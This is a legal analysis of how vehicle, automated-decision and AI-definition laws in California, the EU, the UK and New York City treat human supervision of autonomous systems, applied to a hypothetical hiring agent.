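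An agent's purchase can form a valid contract and still break the law. Federal law requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before it obtains a background report from a background-check vendor. If the agent skips that step, the employer owes the vendor payment and has also broken the law. If an applicant sued under California law for the resulting harm, AB 316 would prevent the employer from blaming the agent's autonomy, whichever approval setting the employer had chosen.

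## Self-driving vehicles: definitions that depend on a human who is watching

UETA's definition depends on whether a person reviewed what a program did. A definition in vehicle law has to account for what a person in the car is doing while the software steers, because she may be driving, supervising or just riding along. California adopted its first definition in 2012 and revised it after a dispute in December 2016, when Uber cited its safety drivers as a reason not to get a permit.

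### A driver made of software

American car safety standards are written for cars with a human driver. Federal regulations define the driver as the person sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and many standards specify where controls or warning lights must be relative to that person. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how these rules applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google thought passengers with controls might override the software and make the car less safe.

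Google suggested that NHTSA could either treat "driver" as meaningless for such a car and ignore the rules that mentioned one, or treat the driving system as the driver. Where a rule concerned the driver's position, NHTSA could use the left front seat. The agency replied in February 2016 that, since no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which meant the software (NHTSA, 2016).

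In the Perplexity case in 2026, the Ninth Circuit read "whoever" as a person. That reading is compatible with NHTSA's interpretation because NHTSA was deciding which part of the car had to be able to work the controls, not whom to punish.

The new reading of "driver" only partly helped Google. The brake standard requires a foot control, and another rule requires that the driver be able to switch the headlamps with a "hand or foot". NHTSA noted that the software has neither. The agency said that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot contradict its plain language, so Google would have to seek an exemption or wait for new rules. Even where the wording was flexible enough, testing compliance was a problem. For example, certain warning lights must be visible to the driver, and NHTSA had no procedure for checking whether a light is visible to software.

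### What the human does at each level

Engineers describe driving automation using the six levels in J3016, a document published by the standards body SAE International. The human has a different task at each level.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives with some help |
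| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions, for example as a local taxi | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives everywhere in all conditions | Nothing |

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Under SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), people using features up to level 2 are driving even if their "feet are off the pedals". People using features at level 3 or above are not driving, even in the driver's seat. A level 2 car and a level 3 car may look the same from the pavement, with the wheel turning by itself and the person's hands in her lap, but only the person in the level 2 car has to watch the road.

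J3016 assigns each feature a level according to how the manufacturer designed the feature to be used, so a test drive cannot determine the level. One car can have several features at different levels. SAE International called the levels "technical rather than legal" in an early summary, but California later wrote them into its law.

### Uber in San Francisco

In 2012 the California Legislature defined autonomous technology as technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle" without active physical control or monitoring by a human. The definition excluded driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, that could not drive the car without a human controlling or monitoring it. Under the resulting rules, a company needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test autonomous vehicles on public roads.

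On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. A driver and an engineer sat in the front of each car, ready to take over, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Anthony Levandowski, Uber's head of self-driving technology, argued that the definition did not cover the cars because they could not drive without constant monitoring. In his *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which thousands of people in the area drove without a DMV permit. He said Uber had asked the DMV how its technology was different and had received no answer.

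In a letter sent on the day of the launch, reprinted in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016), the DMV called the service illegal and described what a permit was for, but did not address this reading of the definition. Permit holders had to show that they could pay for accidents, train their test drivers, and report collisions and any time someone had to disengage the technology for safety. Twenty companies, with 130 vehicles and more than 480 test drivers between them, had accepted these duties. Two days after the letter, Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the state Attorney General's office, threatened to seek an injunction.

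Uber withdrew the cars on December 21, when the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 of them. The stated reason was that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Because Uber withdrew the cars, no court decided whether a car that needs a human to watch it is autonomous. By March 2017, Uber was discussing a permit application with the DMV (Fortune, 2017).

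Uber had a reasonable argument from the text. It is hard to say that a system has the capability to drive unwatched when its own developer says someone must watch it. The DMV could have replied that the software did all the driving and that the people in the front seats were there in case it made a mistake. Courts had the same difficulty with the word "capacity" in the definition of an autodialer.

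The purpose of the permit rules counts strongly against Uber. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* explains that the state's first testing rules, from 2014, required a human in the driver's seat who could take control immediately. If cars that needed that person fell outside the definition, the permit would have covered only cars whose developers already thought they could drive without one, and the least finished systems would have been exempt from the testing rules.

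The comparison with Tesla was harder to rebut because the human had much the same job in an Uber and a Tesla. Uber was working towards removing that human, but the statute had no provision about a company's aims.

### How California changed its definition

The DMV soon rewrote its testing rules. It deleted a definition based on the capability to drive without human control or monitoring, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). The new definition requires that a test vehicle have technology that performs the driving when engaged but needs continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator. Uber had cited this need for supervision as a reason to exempt its cars.

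The revised rules still excluded driver-assistance systems that could not keep driving without "active monitoring", so the DMV had to distinguish monitoring from supervision. Its *Statement of Reasons for Modified Regulatory Text* explained that a test driver supervises how the technology performs the driving task. The distinction is hard to apply when the same person does both by looking through the windshield.

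California approved another revision on April 28, 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the presence of a person who monitors the car and can take over "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The rules also describe an autonomous vehicle as "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at SAE level 3, 4 or 5. This wording would have covered Uber's cars, since Uber was trying to build a car that could drive itself. The DMV may classify a vehicle using the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage, so a company's promise to investors that it will build a driverless car could be used as evidence.

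A company could still repeat Uber's argument under the new definition, because its first sentence requires that the vehicle be "capable of operating without" human control or monitoring. The DMV's original proposal, as described in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), had included the design goal in that sentence too. The statute also refers to capability, and a court could hold that the DMV's rules cannot go beyond the statute.

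### Tesla and level 2

Tesla has treated the driver assistance in its customers' cars as level 2, so under California's rules customers could use it on public roads without anyone holding an autonomous vehicle permit. Tesla did not need to train these drivers, report each time they took over, or provide the $5 million in insurance or other security that permit holders need. The permit Tesla held by 2017 was for its own testing. The federal law on safety defects applied to its customers' cars whatever their level of automation.

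Meanwhile, Tesla's advertising suggested something closer to level 4. From May 2021, its website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV brought a case against Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. The agency announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted an administrative law judge's finding that both names were misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

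The judge proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). A week later, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the DMV's order.

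Customers have had less success in federal court. On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out an order letting California owners sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the owners had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider.

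These cases concern what Tesla said about its cars, not whether it needed a permit for them. The DMV found the advertising false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. The need for human supervision therefore kept Tesla's customers outside the permit rules and also made the company's advertising unlawful. Advertising rules discourage a company from telling regulators that a human must watch while telling buyers that nobody has to, but they do not ensure that the human watches.

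The 2026 definition could reopen the question of whether customers' cars need permits. If Tesla is designing its supervised system to become unsupervised, the DMV might argue that the cars already have the "goal" of level 3 or above. Tesla could reply that each version it sells is designed for a human supervisor, whatever it plans for later versions. The rule does not specify which version's goal counts.

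Tesla also operates cars that need no supervision. In August 2026 Nevada approved Tesla to offer paid rides around Las Vegas in up to 5,000 fully autonomous cars in the first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, may use up to 1,000. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, like the car Google asked about in 2015. It already carries passengers in some American cities, and Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun selling it.

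### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament also used a test of human monitoring, but it did not let manufacturers decide whether their own vehicles meet it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, not an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car with a level 2 system needs someone to watch the road and take the wheel when necessary, so it fails the monitoring condition and is not self-driving under the Act.

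The government must authorise a car before a company can market it as self-driving. Before the car goes into use, an official checks that it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, without a human monitoring it, and that it can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

Authorisation also changes who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the car may need a human to take over, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". She cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but she is still responsible for matters such as insurance. The car's signal to take over must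 leave her enough time to do so, and her immunity ends when that time runs out. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

A passenger's immunity depends on whether the authorised feature is on, so she keeps it even if she watches the road. The company cannot shift responsibility back to her by advising her in the manual to stay alert. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. Most of this is untested, since the government plans to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

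### What carries over to software agents

California and the UK both try to stop companies from avoiding regulation by adding a human to watch the system. California considers what the company is trying to build, and the UK names a responsible company before the system goes into use. A law on AI agents could take either approach. Researchers have already proposed levels of autonomy for agents that resemble SAE's levels of driving automation.

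Legislators should be careful about measuring supervision by counting how often humans step in. California used to require a report of each disengagement, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped this requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Test drivers now have to report a takeover only if it follows a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. A count of how often employees override an agent would have a similar flaw, since a low number could mean that the agent works well or that nobody is checking.

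The rest of the vehicle model depends on a driving system having one task. J3016 and the California rules break that task into parts such as steering, braking, detecting objects and planning maneuvers. A manufacturer also specifies the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. A regulator can then compare the system with a competent human driver on the same roads. Even this comparison is difficult. The California DMV considered requiring independent driving tests but could not devise pass or fail criteria that all testers would apply in the same way, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017).

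No equivalent list of tasks or conditions exists for an agent that can both write software and negotiate with suppliers. The California rules also exclude choosing a destination from the driving task, because they assume that a person does it. An agent often makes the equivalent choice itself, as when someone asks it to cut a company's costs without saying which contracts to cancel.

Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a car. A person in a car can see most of what the software is reacting to and can brake within a second or two, although research on attention suggests people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails. An agent may take hundreds of actions in several programs within a minute, and some, such as sending an email, are impossible to reverse. "Immediate intervention" is realistic only if the agent pauses before it acts.

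Finally, a self-driving car in trouble can usually pull over and stop, which is a "minimal risk condition" under the California rules. But an agent that stops halfway through paying a company's invoices may leave some suppliers paid twice and others unpaid.

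## Automated decisions: how much human involvement takes a system outside the law

Laws on automated decisions focus on the person who decides about somebody else, such as a bank clerk or a recruiter, whereas vehicle law focuses on the person watching the road. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of the decision the clerk or recruiter makes. The European Union, the UK, New York City and California all have stricter rules for decisions that software makes largely by itself. An employer can try to avoid those rules by having a recruiter click through the software's results, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much the recruiter must do for a decision to fall outside them.

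### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the rule goes back to a 1995 directive. In 1992, while that directive was still a proposal, the European Commission warned that computer results look objective, and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and abandon his own responsibility.

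The Commission was worried about people who defer to machines, but Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Read literally, it does not apply when an official signs whatever the computer prints, even though that is the kind of deference the Commission was worried about. Most disputes about Article 22 come from this mismatch.

The definition depends on both human oversight (the decision must be "solely" automated) and effect (it must significantly affect a person). It doesn't mention AI or any technical ability, so nobody has had to update it for language models. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

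A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

### When a credit score is the decision

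The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

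The judges held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. They found the word "decision" broad enough to include the calculation of a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces the score makes an automated decision.

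The judges' main reason was that the opposite answer would have left a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's work would have been mere preparation, and Article 22 would not have applied to it. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody has complained.

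*SCHUFA* extends the rule to some decisions in which a human has the last word, which is closer to the Commission's concern of 1992. However, the judges did not quantify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about what banks do. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another treats the score as a minor factor, the same score could be a decision at the first bank but not at the second, and the agency may not know how much each bank relies on it.

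### Token review at Uber and Ola

Eight months before *SCHUFA*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what the human must do. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how software had assessed them. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Ola case, lists the information they requested, including a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides. The court treated several of the companies' processes as automated decisions.

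Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases of drivers it deactivated for suspected fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found the reviews to be only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, concludes from the case that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The result still depended on the evidence about each driver. In the case BDK Advokati describes, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but it did not have enough evidence to find the same for the fourth.

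European regulators had already stated in joint guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that software had deactivated drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French regulator, which had received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions fell under Article 22 because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it accepts that it temporarily suspended some accounts but denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

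Because the regulator found no reviewer, the fine does not show how much review would have been enough. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same regulator had addressed that question in draft guidance in 2025, under which reviewers need real authority to overrule the software. Recruiters are likely to face the same scrutiny soon. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement work in 2027. Participating regulators will examine tools that screen candidates.

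### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated when an organization takes it with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work.

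The new wording adds the Amsterdam court's point about token review to the statute, but it does not define "meaningful". Government ministers may do that by regulation, with Parliament's approval, for whatever kinds of case they choose. The Act therefore allows the definition to be updated, much as the American statute on supercomputer exports did.

The same section of the Act uses a weaker test for intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval button provides that opportunity even if the person presses it without thinking. A company that has to show meaningful involvement, by contrast, needs evidence of what the person did.

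The UK also reduced the legal consequences of meeting the definition. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells the people affected about the decision and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

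The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, breaks the definition into three questions in *What is ADM?*: whether a system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. A system can meet this definition without using AI. However, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO's draft guidance excludes software that only applies rules a human has already set. That might exempt a script that rejects everyone without a forklift licence, but it would not exempt an agent that works out its own criteria.

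The ICO's draft guidance also requires meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks are not enough, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Automated decision-making*. The ICO consulted on the draft from March to May 2026, but its report *AdTech 3.0* (November 13, 2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Employers often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many that automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy reports that employers tended to call their tools decision support, although often nobody was meaningfully involved. Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this is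 across the country, but the findings suggest that what an employer calls a tool is poor evidence of how its staff use it.

In October 2026 the ICO also began collecting evidence on how businesses control AI agents. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Under the rules on automated decisions, an agent's autonomy brings a company within their scope, so a company that wants to avoid them will point to human involvement instead.

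### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rewrite would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. It would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite abandoned a prohibition that had only limited exceptions.

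The Commission's plan would have kept the word "solely", so it would not have changed how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. It would instead have reduced the burden of falling under the rule, as the UK had done.

Member states resisted the changes to Article 22. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, which the Council's presidency circulated on February 20, 2026, appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 and now have to settle a final text with the European Parliament. Until they do, Article 22 keeps the wording that the court interpreted in *SCHUFA*.

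### New York City's hiring law

The wording of New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, seemed to cover much more than Article 22. The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which is software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. ADP's *New York City limits use of automated tools in employment decisions* (2022) explains that the law covers such a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. A score that a recruiter reads alongside an application would seem to assist her substantially.

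An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity. Suppose 250 men and 150 women apply for a job and the tool picks 30 of the men (12%) and 10 of the women (6.7%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.56. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

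The city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, narrowed its scope in rules it finalized in April 2023. Under those rules, an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment in three situations only:

- It relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- It considers several criteria but gives the output more weight than any other.
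- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human.

FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a guide from a compliance company, summarizes the law as covering tools whose output is the only or most significant criterion in a decision, or overrides a human decision.

For example, the law applies if a recruiter gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview and past experience 30% each. It does not apply if she gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, although the score still decides many close cases. Few recruiters write down such weights, and only the employer can say what they were.

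*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did with this freedom. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices the law requires, and recorded what the search was like for a job seeker. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave it too little weight for the law to apply. Employers do not have to publish or explain that decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is violating the law. The study's title refers to this problem. The students could count published audits, but they had no list of the employers that owed one. The result is still damaging for a law meant to inform applicants, who have no better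 way than the students did to find out whether an employer owes an audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

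The department promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI Consulting carries out these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. More inspections would help with employers that plainly rely on software and publish nothing. They would help less with an employer that claims its recruiters weigh the interview more heavily, because an inspector would have to reconstruct how a recruiter made a decision.

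### California's privacy rules

California moved in the same direction while still drafting its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency writes regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. Its 2023 draft covered technology used to make a decision or to "facilitate" a human one. The November 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially" facilitated human decisions, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. Businesses objected that this would include much ordinary software, and Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to narrow its rules. In May 2025 the agency dropped technology that only assists a human from the draft's coverage.

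The final regulations, approved in September 2025, cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, the reviewer has to meet three conditions:

1. She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
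2. She must review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is the clearest of the tests because a regulator can check each condition, using training records for the first, logs of what the reviewer opened for the second, and the company's procedures for the third. The second condition is the most demanding. A recruiter who reads only the agent's ranking fails it, however much authority she has, because she has not looked at the other relevant information.

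The rules apply to significant decisions, including hiring, by businesses large enough to fall under the privacy law. These businesses must give notice before they use the technology, explain on request how it worked and, in some cases, let people opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses that already use the technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

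California still uses the broader wording in its employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025. They cover a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about a job or another employment benefit. A wide definition burdens employers less there because they were already forbidden to discriminate, with or without software. The privacy rules impose new work on every business they cover, so businesses had more reason to fight over the definition.

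Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took a middle position by covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025 and, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law in 2026.

### The hiring agent's 360 rejections

The hiring agent turns away 360 of the 400 people who apply for the warehouse job. If the company requires human approval only for the final offer, no human sees these rejections, so the result is the same as if it required no approval. The table assumes that the company hires in each place and is large enough for the local law to apply.

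| Law | No human sees the rejections | A recruiter approves each rejection | What follows if the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Applies | Applies if her review is only symbolic | Forbidden unless an exception fits |
| UK, 2025 Act | Applies | Applies if her involvement is not meaningful | Allowed with safeguards |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Applies | Applies if the agent's output outweighs every other criterion, or overrules her | Yearly bias audit and notices |
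| California privacy rules | Apply | Apply if she fails any of the three conditions | Notice, explanation and sometimes an opt-out |

In the EU, the company would struggle to find an exception for rejections that nobody reviews. It could argue that the rejections were necessary for entering into a contract with the person it eventually hires. Under the regulators' joint guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but 400 is few enough for people to read. Consent is also doubtful, since an applicant who needs the job cannot freely refuse.

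In the UK, the same rejections would be lawful with safeguards, but stricter rules apply if a decision is based even "partly" on sensitive data. Avoiding such data is harder for an agent than for a simple scoring program. People mention illnesses, pregnancies and religious commitments in their applications, and an agent that reads free text may take these into account without being asked to.

When a person approves every action, it is less certain whether the system falls outside the law. If the recruiter spends three minutes on each of the 360 rejections, she needs 18 hours. If she spends ten seconds on each, barely enough to read a name and a score, she needs one hour. The company's software would show 360 confirmations in both cases.

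The recruiter may also become less careful as she works. Under California's conditions, her first hundred rejections might then fall outside the rules and her last hundred inside them, even on the same afternoon with the same software. The company would have to decide whether to send notices before it knew how careful she would be, so a cautious company would send them to everyone.

A low number of overrides is ambiguous evidence of how closely a reviewer checks the agent's proposals, as it is for self-driving cars. If she accepts 358 of the agent's 360 proposed rejections, a court might see a resemblance to the banks in *SCHUFA*, which followed poor scores in almost all cases. But she may have accepted so many because most of the applicants were plainly unsuitable.

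*SCHUFA* fits this situation only in part. The case involved three parties, and the judges wanted to prevent a gap between the agency that understood the score and the bank that used it. A company that runs its own agent can be made to explain it. If the company rents the agent from a vendor that keeps its method secret, the gap reappears, and the argument for treating the ranking as the decision becomes much stronger.

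### Choices that come before the decision

All these tests require someone to identify a decision and then look for human involvement in it. This is fairly simple with a credit score, because there is one number and one refusal. The hiring agent makes many smaller choices first. It decides which job sites to use, how to word the advert, what to look for in an application, whom to phone first and whether to try again when nobody answers. It then writes the summary that the recruiter works from.

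Suppose the agent treats living nearby as a sign of reliability and ranks applicants partly by distance. The recruiter sees an applicant in 212th place with a two-line summary that doesn't mention distance. She may open the application and meet all three of California's conditions without learning why the applicant ranked so low. Experiments on human reviewers give further reason to doubt that she would correct the ranking.

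A court could treat the agent's whole run as one decision, which would capture its combined effect on an applicant. But the company could then point to any step a human had approved to argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. The court could instead treat each choice as a separate decision. Most of these would involve no human, but few would be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. For example, an applicant's chances change only slightly if the agent doesn't make a second phone call, or ranks them lower for distance when experience counts for more.

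*SCHUFA* offers a way between the two, because the judges asked which step played the "determining role" in the outcome. For most of the 360 applicants, that step is the ranking, so it is reasonable to require a human there. A company could design its agent to stop at that point and show its criteria as well as its results. This approach does not help people who never applied. If the agent advertised only on a site used mainly by young men, nobody rejected the women who did not see the advert, so there may be no decision about them for a human to review.

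### The vendor as the employer's agent

American discrimination law offers a different way to assign responsibility, as *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates. Workday sells software that many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

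Federal employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that the software company Workday could count as an agent if, as the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. "Agent" in its old legal sense refers here to the company, not to its software. Lin distinguished Workday's product from a tool that simply applies an employer's criteria, such as a spreadsheet filter, because it allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She declined to distinguish between decisions made by software and those made by people. The ruling came early in the case and did not establish that Workday had discriminated.

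Lin's test depends on the task the employer has handed over. Two years later, in its reasoning about Perplexity's shopping assistant under a different statute, the Ninth Circuit considered whose computer made the connection. If the warehouse company rents its hiring agent, the vendor could be liable under Lin's approach when the agent rejects 360 people without anyone reviewing them. If a recruiter really reviews each applicant, the vendor has a better argument that the employer kept the task for itself. The employer has no such argument in any of the three settings, because the ban on discrimination applies to its hiring whether a person, a program or both rejected the applicant.

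## United States definitions of AI and the OECD text that many of them copy

New York City's hiring law and California's privacy rules depend mainly on what an employer does with software, so neither relies much on a definition of AI. Many other American laws start by defining AI, and most of the wording of their definitions comes from two texts. Congress enacted one for the Department of Defense in 2018. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted the other in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The defense text explicitly mentions software agents. The OECD's original text describes systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", a phrase that is hard to apply when one agent sets a goal for another.

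### Five definitions in one

Section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019 was the first definition of AI that Congress enacted. Under it, "artificial intelligence" includes any of the following:

1. A system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that learns from data and gets better at its task.
2. A system that solves tasks calling for humanlike abilities, such as perception, planning, communication or physical action.
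3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task".
5. A system built to behave rationally, such as "an intelligent software agent or embodied robot" that pursues its goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

The phrase "software agent" predates today's agents. In his entry on this statute in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton traces the fifth item to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In that tradition, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The description still fits a language model that plans, calls tools and reads the results.

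Section 238(g) uses both human oversight and capability to define AI, but a system has to meet only one of the alternatives. Adding oversight therefore rarely takes a system out of the definition, although a lack of oversight can bring one in. If a recruiter approves everything the hiring agent does, the agent may well have "significant human oversight", but it still meets other alternatives because it is a software agent that plans and acts, and it runs on a neural network.

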